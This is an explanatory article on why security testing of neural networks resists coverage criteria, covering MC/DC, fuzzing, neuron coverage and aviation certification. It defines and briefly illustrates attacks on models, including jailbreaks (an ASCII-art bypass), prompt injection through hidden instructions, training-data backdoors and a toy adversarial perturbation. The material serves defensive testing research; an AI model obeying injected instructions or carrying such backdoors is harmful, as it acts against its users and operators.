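# Why security testing of neural networks is costly and resists test-coverage criteria

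## Security testing, test coverage and neural networks

Security testing is the search for ways an attacker could make a computer system do what its owner wants to prevent. Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary software, engineers use the two together. They run their tests, a tool records which lines of code ran, and they write more tests for the lines that did not. This routine works poorly for neural networks, the technology behind image recognition and chatbots, so testers have had to look for other ways to judge whether they have tested enough.

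### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces other numbers, such as one score for "stop sign" and another for "speed limit". Layers of neurons compute the output from the input. A neuron is a short formula that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero.

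Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3, its weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and its constant is zero. The total is 1.0 − 0.6, so the activation is 0.4. If the second number rises from 3 to 6, the total falls to −0.2 and the activation is zero. In a feedforward network, the simplest design, each layer's activations become the next layer's inputs and never loop back.

A program, not a person, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters. A large network can have hundreds of billions of them, according to the US National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a committee report on ten open problems in computer security. A language model is a network trained on text to predict the next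 fragment, and it writes its answers one fragment at a time. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as e-mail, files or payments, so that its output can trigger actions.

### What an attacker changes

Ordinary testing checks whether a program works for the people who will use it. If a payment program fails on one input in a billion, few customers will notice. But an attacker looks for that input and, having found it, can send it repeatedly. According to the National Academies, security differs from most branches of engineering because the people responsible for it must always reckon with a capable, well-resourced adversary who gains from the failure. The committee also warns that cyber risk is not random in the way actuarial risks are. A low failure rate on typical inputs is therefore weak evidence of security.

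*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers partly by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can use the same calculus that adjusts the weights to reduce error in training to adjust an image's pixels to increase it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, but recent methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Criminals often use simpler techniques. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised by cropping, masking and blurring.

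Testers look for several types of failure, and the names recur throughout the field.

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets it wrong.
- A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developer has forbidden. In one case a chatbot that refused a forbidden word in plain English gave way when the attacker drew the word as a picture out of keyboard characters.
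- Prompt injection works through instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, which the model then follows against the wishes of its user or operator. (Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect prompt injection and use the shorter term more widely.)
- A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when a secret trigger is present, for instance a small white square in the image.
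- Data extraction is the recovery of a model's training data, which may include private records, by means of well-chosen prompts.

The National Academies trace prompt injection to a design that engineers had already learned to avoid from older software. In this design, documents and instructions enter the network by the same path, so nothing in the input reliably marks which is which.

Cryptographers can prove that certain ciphers are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. Confidence in these defences therefore depends largely on how they are tested.

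### Test cases, oracles and coverage criteria

A test case is an input that a tester selects for the system. The tester runs the system on that input and compares what happens with what should happen. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the result is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, counts a wide range of things as oracles, including a list of expected outputs, a property that must always hold, a comparison between two programs that should agree, and a person's judgment.

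An oracle that treats the program's recorded behaviour as correct will catch later changes, but as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes, it cannot reveal a fault that already existed when the behaviour was recorded. Sometimes nobody can readily say what the correct output is. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) gives machine-learning components as an example. Testers can check a payment program against its rulebook, but they have no ready rulebook for judging whether a chatbot's reply would have helped a burglar.

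A coverage criterion specifies what a set of tests must exercise and measures how much of it they have exercised. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for engineers who write or certify aircraft software, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) insist that coverage is a measure and that the term "coverage testing" is confused. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, which state what the software should do, and then measure coverage to see how much of the code those tests reached.

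### One rule and four tests

Suppose a payment program has a single rule, which blocks a payment if the amount exceeds the limit and there is no approval. In code, this is an "if" statement with one line under it that blocks the payment. The rule is a decision with two conditions, each true or false, so there are four possible cases.

| Payment | Amount exceeds limit | No approval | Correct result |
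|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unapproved | true | true | block |
| Large, approved | true | false | allow |
| Small, unapproved | false | true | allow |
| Small, approved | false | false | allow |

Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once. The test with the large, unapproved payment achieves that alone, because it reaches both the "if" and the line beneath it. If the programmer typed "or" where the rule has "and", the program would still block that payment, and the test would pass with 100% coverage despite the error. Hayhurst and colleagues regard statement coverage as a minimum at best.

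Branch coverage requires tests in which the decision comes out both ways. Their tutorial uses the term "decision coverage", which is equivalent for a single "if". Two tests are enough, such as the large, unapproved payment and the small, approved one. These tests also do not detect the mistaken "or", because the program blocks the payment when both conditions are true and allows it when both are false, whether "and" or "or" joins them. A program that ignores approvals and blocks every large payment would also pass.

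Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Here that takes three tests. The first is a large, unapproved payment, which the program should block. The other two each change one condition from the first, giving a large, approved payment and a small, unapproved one, and the program should allow both. The large, approved payment exposes both of the mistakes above, because each faulty program blocks it.

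Adding a test of the small, approved payment makes the testing exhaustive. This test is not quite redundant, because a programmer could write a rule that blocks whenever the two conditions have the same value. That program would pass all three MC/DC tests but block small payments with a valid approval.

For one decision with *n* separate conditions, branch coverage takes two tests, MC/DC in general at least *n* + 1, and exhaustive testing 2ⁿ. The difference is small for two conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of aircraft equipment. Roughly four in five had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, exhaustive testing of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years (about 69 billion tests), while the MC/DC minimum of 37 tests would take less than half a second. The aviation guidance of the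 time called for MC/DC only in the most critical class of airborne software, and NASA's software handbook still recommends it where running all 2ⁿ combinations is impractical.

Engineers use coverage figures to find code that no test has reached, which may do something nobody asked for. They also use them to choose the next tests, because when they see a gap they can work out which requirement the missing test belongs to. Coverage also gives a team an agreed point at which to stop testing. Without one, the team would have to rely on judgment alone because, as Hayhurst and colleagues observe, nobody has managed to define an objective test measure of software quality.

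Tests written from the code cannot find a requirement that the programmers left out, a point the tutorial takes from the aviation guidance. In the payment program, an attacker can move a large sum by splitting it into two payments just under the limit. All four tests pass and coverage is complete, but the tests do not reveal that the program lacks a check for split payments.

### Fuzzing

Security testers use coverage in a more automatic way, to guide fuzzers. A fuzzer feeds a program masses of malformed input and watches for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few valid files, changes some bytes at random, runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran. It keeps a changed file, to alter further, only if that file reached code that no earlier file had reached. Over millions of runs, the kept files reach deeper into the program.

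Fuzzing uses crashes to detect errors. A program that writes to memory it should not touch will often crash, and attackers can exploit many errors of this sort. Nobody has to specify the correct output for each input file, so a fuzzer can run unattended for years. Google (2014) described such an effort on FFmpeg, an open-source library that browsers and media players use to decode video. Google's engineers began with trivial mutations, about 500 processor cores and sample files that were easy to find. After more than two years, they were using 2,000 cores, more complex mutations and sample files that improved code coverage. The National Academies say fuzzing is widely used because it brings immediate benefits and does not waste developers' time on false alarms.

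FFmpeg also shows what fuzzing misses. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability there, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times. The count comes from Anthropic's own account of what its product can do. But in July InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) covered another FFmpeg flaw of the same age, PixelSmash, which JFrog Security Research had disclosed and which could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer through a crafted media file. A test that runs a line checks it only for the values the line handles at that moment, and only for symptoms that the oracle can detect.

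The choice of oracle may be the more serious limit. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, compares twelve tools that adjust their tests to feedback and finds that only two have an oracle specific to security. The others rely on signs such as crashes and gains in coverage. Someone who gets past a login or reads another customer's records leaves no such sign. Neither does a jailbreak, because the chatbot returns fluent text and the program keeps running normally. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds that testing neural networks involves a very large problem domain and lacks a reliable criterion for when to stop.

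### The problem as the National Academies state it

*Cyber Hard Problems*, a National Academies report, makes two separate statements about these difficulties. One, in its discussion of risk assessment, concerns cyber systems in general, with or without AI. Buyers mostly have to trust the vendor's word, perhaps with the help of red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and look for failures. The report says that red teaming provides limited coverage, requires expertise and is expensive. These are practical limits that more money and more experts would presumably ease.

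The other statement, under the heading of artificial intelligence, is that a claim that a neural network "will never do this" is often impossible to assure. Training turns a vast body of data into as many as hundreds of billions of parameters, and even a person with full access to all of them cannot reliably predict what the network will do. The committee does not attribute this problem to budgets. It did not find that red teaming of neural networks costs too much, and merging the two passages into that finding would misread them. Both statements are also expert judgments, not measurements. The word "often" leaves room for exceptions. Vassilev and colleagues count formal verification, the mathematical proof of properties of a model's output, among the more promising defences against adversarial examples, although the computation it requires limits its use.

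Testing an ordinary system from the outside is unreliable because the system may have hidden states and hidden logic, so the committee wants evaluators to see inside. The National Academies call direct evaluation with transparency the only way to reach fully confident judgments about security. But an evaluator who looks inside a neural network finds its parameters, and the committee says these do not yield reliable predictions. It therefore asks for advances that would make models easier to audit, and for guardrails outside the model that do not depend on its training. In April 2026 the Academies held a two-day meeting where specialists discussed, among other things, how to adapt existing cybersecurity tools to AI. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) reports that the meeting was meant to inform a paper on research priorities and gaps.

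## Why running every line of code leaves a neural network untested

Code coverage is an existing tool that works on a neural network without any adaptation. An engineer can attach it to an image classifier, run a single photograph through the network and get a score of about 100% for the code that does the calculation. The score is accurate, but it is almost no evidence of how the classifier will behave. In ordinary software a high score is at least some evidence, because four premises more or less hold there:

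- The code spells out the cases that the program distinguishes.
- The elements to cover, such as lines or branches, are few enough for a team to cover them.
- Inputs that exercise the same element tend to pass or fail together, so one test can stand in for many.
- The tester knows the right result of each test.

The single-rule payment program meets all four. Its "if" statement contains both conditions, which combine into only four cases. If the limit is 1,000, the program treats payments of 400 and 401 the same way. The right answer for every case is in the rulebook.

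### The cases are in the weights

A forward pass is one run of a network's calculation, from input to output. In a simple classifier, its code is a short loop that computes each layer's activations in turn, followed by a line that returns the label with the highest score. Every line runs whether the input is a photograph of a stop sign, a photograph of a cat or a square of random noise.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), a paper on fuzzing neural networks, points out that many branches in real implementations depend on the size of the network's layers and hardly any on the values in the input. Different inputs therefore often follow the same lines and branches, even though the network responds to them differently. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered file only if it reaches new code, so on a network it would soon find none to keep.

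Stricter criteria do not help much. Even if a programmer writes the step that turns negative totals into zero as an "if" statement, a single typical image covers both branches, because all the neurons share that statement and the image makes some totals positive and others negative. MC/DC adds nothing to branch coverage in this case, because the decision has only one condition.

A neural network distinguishes a stop sign from a speed limit sign using its weights, which the program loads as data. If an engineer replaced the trained weights with the random numbers the network started with, the classifier would be guessing, but the same photograph would still produce the same code coverage. The coverage would also be the same if the weights contained a backdoor. More generally, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a network's control flow does not represent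 what it learned in training. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) similarly states that an auditor cannot tell whether a model is safe by reading its code.

### The other lists are too long

Instead of counting lines of code, a tester might count states of the network, treating each neuron as a switch that is on when its activation is positive and off when it is zero. Each input then produces one pattern of switches, and the tester could try to produce every pattern. The table gives the number of patterns for a small network and the number of possible inputs for two simple tasks. A token is a fragment of text, the unit a language model reads and writes.

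| What the tests would have to cover | Calculation | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns of 1,000 neurons | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10³⁰¹ at most |
| Images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| Prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000²⁰ | 10⁹⁴ |

The first figure is an upper bound, because the weights make some of the patterns impossible. Still, a computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished only about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

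It is fair to object that most of these images are noise and most of these prompts are gibberish. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, consider colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, of which there are more than 10⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. For the images that a camera could actually capture, they cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound. So leaving out the noise makes the number enormously smaller and changes nothing for the tester. (An attacker, in any case, is free to send noise.)

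Code coverage gives testers a finite goal when a program has too many possible inputs to try. The number of lines to cover grows with the length of the program, however many inputs are possible, and a team can work through even several hundred thousand lines. In a neural network, a single input runs every line, but no number of inputs will produce every pattern of neuron activation. Researchers have since looked for criteria that require more testing than line coverage but less than covering every pattern, mostly based on individual neurons.

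### Neighbouring inputs can get different answers

In ordinary code, one test can reasonably stand in for many, because inputs that take the same path run the same instructions, which a programmer wrote to handle all of them. This reasoning can fail badly for a neural network, which may handle one input correctly but get an adversarial example very close to it wrong.

Suppose a single neuron adds up the 784 pixels of a small image, each multiplied by either 0.01 or −0.01, and classifies the image as a seven if the total is positive. An image of a seven gives a total of 10. Suppose also that every pixel has room to go up or down by 3 grey levels out of 255, a change a person would hardly notice. If each pixel goes up or down by that amount at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.8. An attacker who knows the weights will instead lower every pixel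 with a positive weight and raise every pixel with a negative one. Every change then reduces the total, which falls by 23.5 to −13.5, and the neuron no longer classifies the image as a seven.

A tester trying random changes of this size would almost never find the failure that the attacker finds on the first attempt. Real networks have many layers and are not simple sums, but one common explanation of adversarial examples is that much the same thing happens inside them.

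In a network of the kind described here, once the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, each output score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A change in the pixels can therefore change the label from right to wrong without switching any neuron on or off. Even a test set that produced all 10³⁰¹ patterns could still miss failures within each one.

Inputs that fool one network often fool others trained differently and on different data, as the National Academies note. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, connect this to earlier findings that adversarial examples fill large, connected regions of the input space rather than scattered pockets. The larger these regions are, the more likely those of two networks are to overlap, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one network and use it on another. Full coverage would require finding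 all the overlapping regions, and Cox and Bunzel doubt that testing can achieve even adequate coverage. Their conclusion is plausible but unproven, and part of their case rests on a result about how hard it is to train a different and much simpler kind of classifier.

### The right result may be unknown

A coverage tool counts a test once the program has run, even if no one can judge the result. Judging is easy for handwritten digits, because a tester can assume that a seven with slightly altered pixels is still a seven. But testers often need a written policy to decide whether a chatbot's reply is a failure, and frequently a second model to apply that policy.

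Ordinary software offers some evidence of how much coverage depends on this premise. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 language models write more than 100,000 test cases for 318 Java methods. Each method came in two versions, one with a known bug and one with the bug fixed. Some coverage measures usefully indicated how well tests written from the fixed version would catch the bug if it came back, but coverage did not reliably indicate whether tests written from the buggy version would expose the bug. This is probably because tests written from buggy code, like oracles built from recorded behaviour, encode the existing fault as correct behaviour.

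### Does ordinary software do any better?

A software engineer might object that this holds neural networks to a stricter standard than ordinary code. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and nobody expects a team to try them all. Researchers have also argued for decades about whether coverage predicts the discovery of faults even in ordinary code. On this view, engineers who accept a weak measure for ordinary code should accept one for neural networks too.

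*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) provides the main evidence that code coverage is a weak measure of how well tests find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random subsets from the developers' tests for five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They planted small faults in the programs, such as a changed constant or a reversed condition, and counted how many each subset caught. Subsets with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also contained more tests, which explained much of the difference.

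To separate the two effects, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared subsets of the same size. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when coverage and fault-finding put the subsets in the same order and 0 when the two are unrelated. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the subsets and the type of coverage. Stricter criteria were no better than statement coverage at predicting fault-finding. They advised developers not to use coverage as a target, and suggested that the aviation industry's MC/DC rule might raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

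The remark about aviation goes further than Inozemtseva and Holmes's data. Their subsets rarely reached very high coverage, whereas the rule requires 100%, and they measured a related criterion, not MC/DC itself. The gap in coverage matters because some studies have found a benefit only near the top of the scale. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes one by Chekam and colleagues, in which failure detection rose significantly only once coverage was high. Inozemtseva and Holmes anticipated this and argued that a benefit which appears only at 90% coverage is of no use to most developers, but that argument doesn't cover makers of flight-control software, who have to reach 100%.

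Six years later, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), with Holmes among the eight authors, made a more basic reply in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argued that comparing random subsets of equal size is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise something, and the number of tests follows from that, rather than drawing tests at random until they have, say, 30. Size and coverage therefore rise together, and holding one fixed is bound to weaken the apparent effect of the other.

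Chen and colleagues studied 231 real faults from Java projects. They went through the existing tests in random order and kept a test only if it raised coverage. At each step, they compared the kept tests with the same number of tests picked at random. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. But when a set that detected a fault was reduced to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault.

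In ordinary software, then, coverage is a modest guide to which test to add next and a good way to find code that no test has run. Inozemtseva and Holmes also recommend it for the second use. For a neural network, it helps with neither. The code for a forward pass has no separate cases for different inputs, so a single input brings the score to its maximum. After that, no test can raise the score, and there is no unexecuted code left to find. The correlation studies couldn't be repeated on a forward pass either, because a correlation needs scores that vary and every test set would score the same.

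Neural networks have larger input spaces than ordinary software, and their right answers are harder to know, but these are only differences of degree. Inputs that fail despite being close to ones that work are harder to classify, because ordinary code has them too. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless formula for measuring its error. It labelled 98% of the validation images correctly, and no image in the dataset triggered the fault in the formula. Their fuzzer, which they guided by the network's activations because line coverage would have been useless, quickly found altered images that made the calculation return "not a number", meaning an invalid result. The fault was an ordinary programming mistake on a line that had already run without trouble.

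In ordinary software, a line of code can work for one value and fail for a similar one, though this happens less often than in a neural network. But an engineer who reads the line can work out which values will break it and write a test for them. Reading a classifier's code doesn't reveal why one altered stop sign fools it and another does not, so a tester can't use the code to choose test inputs in the same way.

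### Code coverage around the model

A deployed model is surrounded by ordinary software, such as the code that decodes image files, splits text into tokens, checks a user's permissions or carries out the payments an agent requests. People write this code as explicit cases, so the four premises hold for it about as well as for any other program. If an agent can send money, the rule that blocks large unapproved payments should still get its three MC/DC tests, whatever the model does. Media decoders should be tested this way too, because an error like those in FFmpeg could let an attacker in without fooling the model.

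The National Academies find that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to software that contains machine learning. This is sensible advice, as long as nobody treats code coverage as evidence that the model resists attack. If a company reports 95% coverage for an AI product, the figure describes, at most, how much of the surrounding code was tested.

### What aviation asks for instead

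Code coverage has a more formal role in aviation than in most industries. DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for airborne software, sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure would be. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, requires full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), Level B requires full branch coverage, and Level C requires full statement coverage.

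Manufacturers would like to use neural networks in aircraft for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. The code for a network's forward pass contains few decisions, so a handful of well-chosen inputs might achieve 100% of the required coverage, even at Level A.

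The greater obstacle is that aviation engineers must also trace their source code back to requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that existing guidance assumes people design software for other people to understand and audit. In machine learning, the training process produces the detailed design, and engineers cannot trace it directly to what the aircraft needs, so certification faces the same problem of missing cases.

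The committee has therefore been drafting a separate standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The August 2025 draft centres on "learning assurance", which means controlling the process that produces the weights. Developers set requirements for the model's performance, data quality and development process, and must show that the model performs above agreed thresholds with an acceptable error rate.

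These thresholds may be hard to reach. Goldman and Tsotsos say a key aircraft component must fail less than once per billion flight hours, while the best classifiers on a standard image test mislabeled about one image in 100, even with five guesses per image. The gap is large, even though the two rates use different units and other parts of the aircraft can catch a wrong label.

The first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and developers may use it only up to Level C. They cannot use it for functions at Levels A and B, where DO-178C calls for branch coverage or MC/DC, so it does not replace MC/DC with something better suited to networks. SAE International and EUROCAE had about 1,800 comments to resolve from a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*,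 a list of the committee's documents, gives June 2027 as the target for a paper of supporting information.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and is meant to prepare the industry for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules of each branch of aviation.

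In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 leaves information security out of scope, so a developer could meet the whole 2025 draft without anyone having attacked the model. The committee approved a subgroup on security in July 2025, and EUROCAE lists its assessment of the security concerns as a draft due at the end of 2026.

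## Neuron coverage and whether it finds failures

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test has activated above a threshold. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed it in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a substitute for line coverage, and researchers designed most later criteria to repair its weaknesses. Unlike line coverage, it depends on the network's weights. It also requires testers to cover only 1,000 items in a network of 1,000 neurons, instead of up to 10³⁰¹ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

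In symbols, let *a*(*n*, *x*) be the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*. For a set of tests *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t* that the tester chooses,

neuron coverage = |{*n* ∈ *N* : *a*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

where the bars mean "the number of". The reasoning is the same as for lines of code. If no test has activated a neuron, nobody has tested whatever that neuron contributes when it is on.

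### Full coverage with a gap in it

Suppose a payment filter receives one number, *x*, between 0 and 1, and should block every payment. It has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

The filter blocks the payment when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 0.05. At least one of the neurons is always zero, so the sum is the distance between *x* and 0.5.

| *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Sum | Result |
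|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | block |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | block |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | allow (wrong) |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | allow (wrong) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | block |

A tester who tries only 0 and 1 sees the filter block both payments. The test at 0 activates *h*₂ and the test at 1 activates *h*₁, so neuron coverage is 100%. Yet every payment from 0.45 to 0.55, a tenth of the range, gets through. The filter fails when both neurons are nearly off at the same time, but neuron coverage records each neuron separately.

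### Finer and stricter criteria

A year after DeepXplore, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues published *DeepGauge* (2018), a set of criteria meant to replace the crude division of neurons into on and off. For k-multisection coverage, the tester runs the training data through the network, records each neuron's lowest and highest activation, and divides the range between them into *k* equal sections.

multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test has reached) / (*k* × |*N*|)

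In the payment filter, both neurons range from 0 to 0.5, so dividing each range into ten gives sections 0.05 wide. Nine tests at 0.575, 0.625 and so on up to 0.975 reach the upper nine sections of *h*₁. Their mirror images, from 0.425 down to 0.025, do the same for *h*₂. The lowest sections need no extra tests, because each neuron is zero whenever the other is on. These 18 tests therefore reach all 20 sections, but none falls in the gap. If the tester had drawn 18 inputs at random, the chance of at least one falling in the gap would have been 85%.

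Requiring tests to cover every *combination* of sections would help. Both neurons are in their lowest section only between 0.45 and 0.55, so the tester would have to try a payment in the gap. But this works partly because the gap is exactly as wide as the section. If the filter blocked everything with a sum above 0.01, a test at 0.46 would cover the same combination but miss the gap. There are also too many combinations to test. With ten sections each, 1,000 neurons have up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which brings back the problem that neuron coverage was supposed to avoid.

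DeepGauge also contains criteria for unusual activations. Boundary coverage gives each neuron two regions, one below the lowest activation in training and one above the highest, and scores the share of these regions that the tests have reached:

boundary coverage = (regions reached below the minimum or above the maximum) / (2 × |*N*|)

A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the region above the maximum. The rationale is that failures may occur at activation values the network never reached in training. The payment filter's failures, however, occur inside the training range. If the training data ran from 0 to 1, no valid payment can push either neuron outside its training range, so boundary coverage stays at zero whichever valid payments the tester tries.

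Top-k coverage compares neurons with their neighbours, not with a fixed threshold. A neuron counts as covered once it has been among the *k* most active in its layer:

top-k coverage = |{*n* ∈ *N* : *n* is among the top *k* of its layer for some *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

With *k* = 1, the tests at 0 and 1 again score 100%.

Sun and colleagues' sign-sign coverage was inspired by MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Sign-sign coverage applies this idea to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover the pair (*a*, *b*) if *a* and *b* both switch between on and off from one test to the other, while every other neuron in *a*'s layer keeps its state. The score is the share of pairs that the tests cover.

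This criterion does find the gap. The filter's output counts as a third neuron, which is on when the filter blocks. Between the tests at 0 and 1, both hidden neurons switch but the output does not, so the score is zero. To show that *h*₁ can switch the output by itself, the tester needs an input where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both off, and the only one is 0.5. The tests 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 score 100%, and the test at 0.5 exposes the failure. The example favors the criterion, though, because the filter should block every input, so any change in its output is a failure. A classifier that should answer "stop sign" to some images and "speed limit" to others changes its output even when every answer is correct, so tests can score 100% without finding a failure.

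### Surprise and spread

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) gave up counting parts of the network. Their surprise adequacy measures how much the network's activations on a test differ from its activations on the training data. The tester picks one layer and treats its activations as a point in space. One version of the measure estimates how densely the training examples of the predicted class are packed around that point:

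surprise(*x*) = −log(estimated density of training points at *x*)

The other version uses distances. Let *x*ₐ be the training example nearest to the input in the class the network predicted, and let *x*_b be the example nearest to *x*ₐ in any other class.

surprise(*x*) = distance(*x*, *x*ₐ) / distance(*x*ₐ, *x*_b)

Surprise coverage divides a chosen range of surprise values into sections and measures the share of sections that the tests have reached. Whether it would help with the payment filter depends on the training data. If that data was spread evenly from 0 to 1, a payment of 0.5 is no more surprising than the payments the filter blocks. A backdoor that an attacker planted through the training data would presumably raise the same problem, because surprise is measured against data that already includes examples with the trigger.

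The NLC criterion, short for neural coverage, came from Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023). It was meant to end both the reliance on thresholds and the habit of treating neurons one at a time. It uses covariance, which measures how far two neurons vary together across the tests (for a neuron paired with itself, this is its variance). For each layer, the tester adds up the absolute covariance of every pair of neurons *i* and *j*, and then sums over the layers:

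NLC = Σ over layers Σ over *i*, *j* |cov(*i*, *j*)|

For the hidden layer of the payment filter, the tests at 0 and 1 give a score of 0.25, the highest any set of payments can reach. Adding the test at 0.5, the only one that fails, makes the neurons vary less on average and lowers the score by a third, to about 0.17. Statement coverage and neuron coverage, by contrast, can never fall when someone adds a test, which is partly why they can be used to track progress.

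NLC has no natural maximum either. If an engineer doubled every activation in a layer and halved the weights that the next layer applies to them, the network would give the same answers, but that layer's score would quadruple. Engineers therefore can't use a particular score to decide that testing is complete.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) observed this drop in *Antidote or Placebo?* when they added adversarial texts to sets of ordinary texts for three language models. NLC fell in all 13 comparisons. A modified version of NLC keeps only the tests that raise the score, but its result then depends on the order of the tests.

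### Coverage and failures in image and speech networks

A toy network proves only that full coverage can coexist with an obvious failure. The criteria could still be useful if, on real networks, test sets with higher coverage usually contained more failures. Early evaluations seemed to show this, because coverage rose when researchers added adversarial examples to a set of ordinary inputs.

But adding more images of any kind can raise coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one that studied Java faults, checked this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* with an image classifier called ResNet-20. A set of 5,000 ordinary images gave multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

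In their main study, Chen and colleagues compared test sets of the same size. They used nine pairs of networks and datasets, covering handwritten digits, photographs, steering for self-driving cars and spoken words. For each pair and each method of making adversarial inputs, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of adversarial inputs, and repeated this at two smaller sizes. Then they computed the rank correlation between coverage and the adversarial share. The table shows the results at the largest size for two of the criteria, across the 29 combinations of network and method.

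| Correlation with the share of adversarial inputs | Multisection coverage | Strong neuron activation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.4 or more | 1 | 5 |
| Positive, below 0.4 | 6 | 9 |
| Not statistically significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

Strong neuron activation coverage was the best of the five neuron criteria in the study, but it reached a moderate correlation in only about one case in six. For one of the steering networks, multisection coverage had a correlation of −0.99, so the test sets with the most adversarial images had the lowest coverage. When the test sets contained only ordinary inputs, no criterion had even a moderate correlation with the share of inputs the networks got wrong.

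Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues tried it only in a small side experiment.

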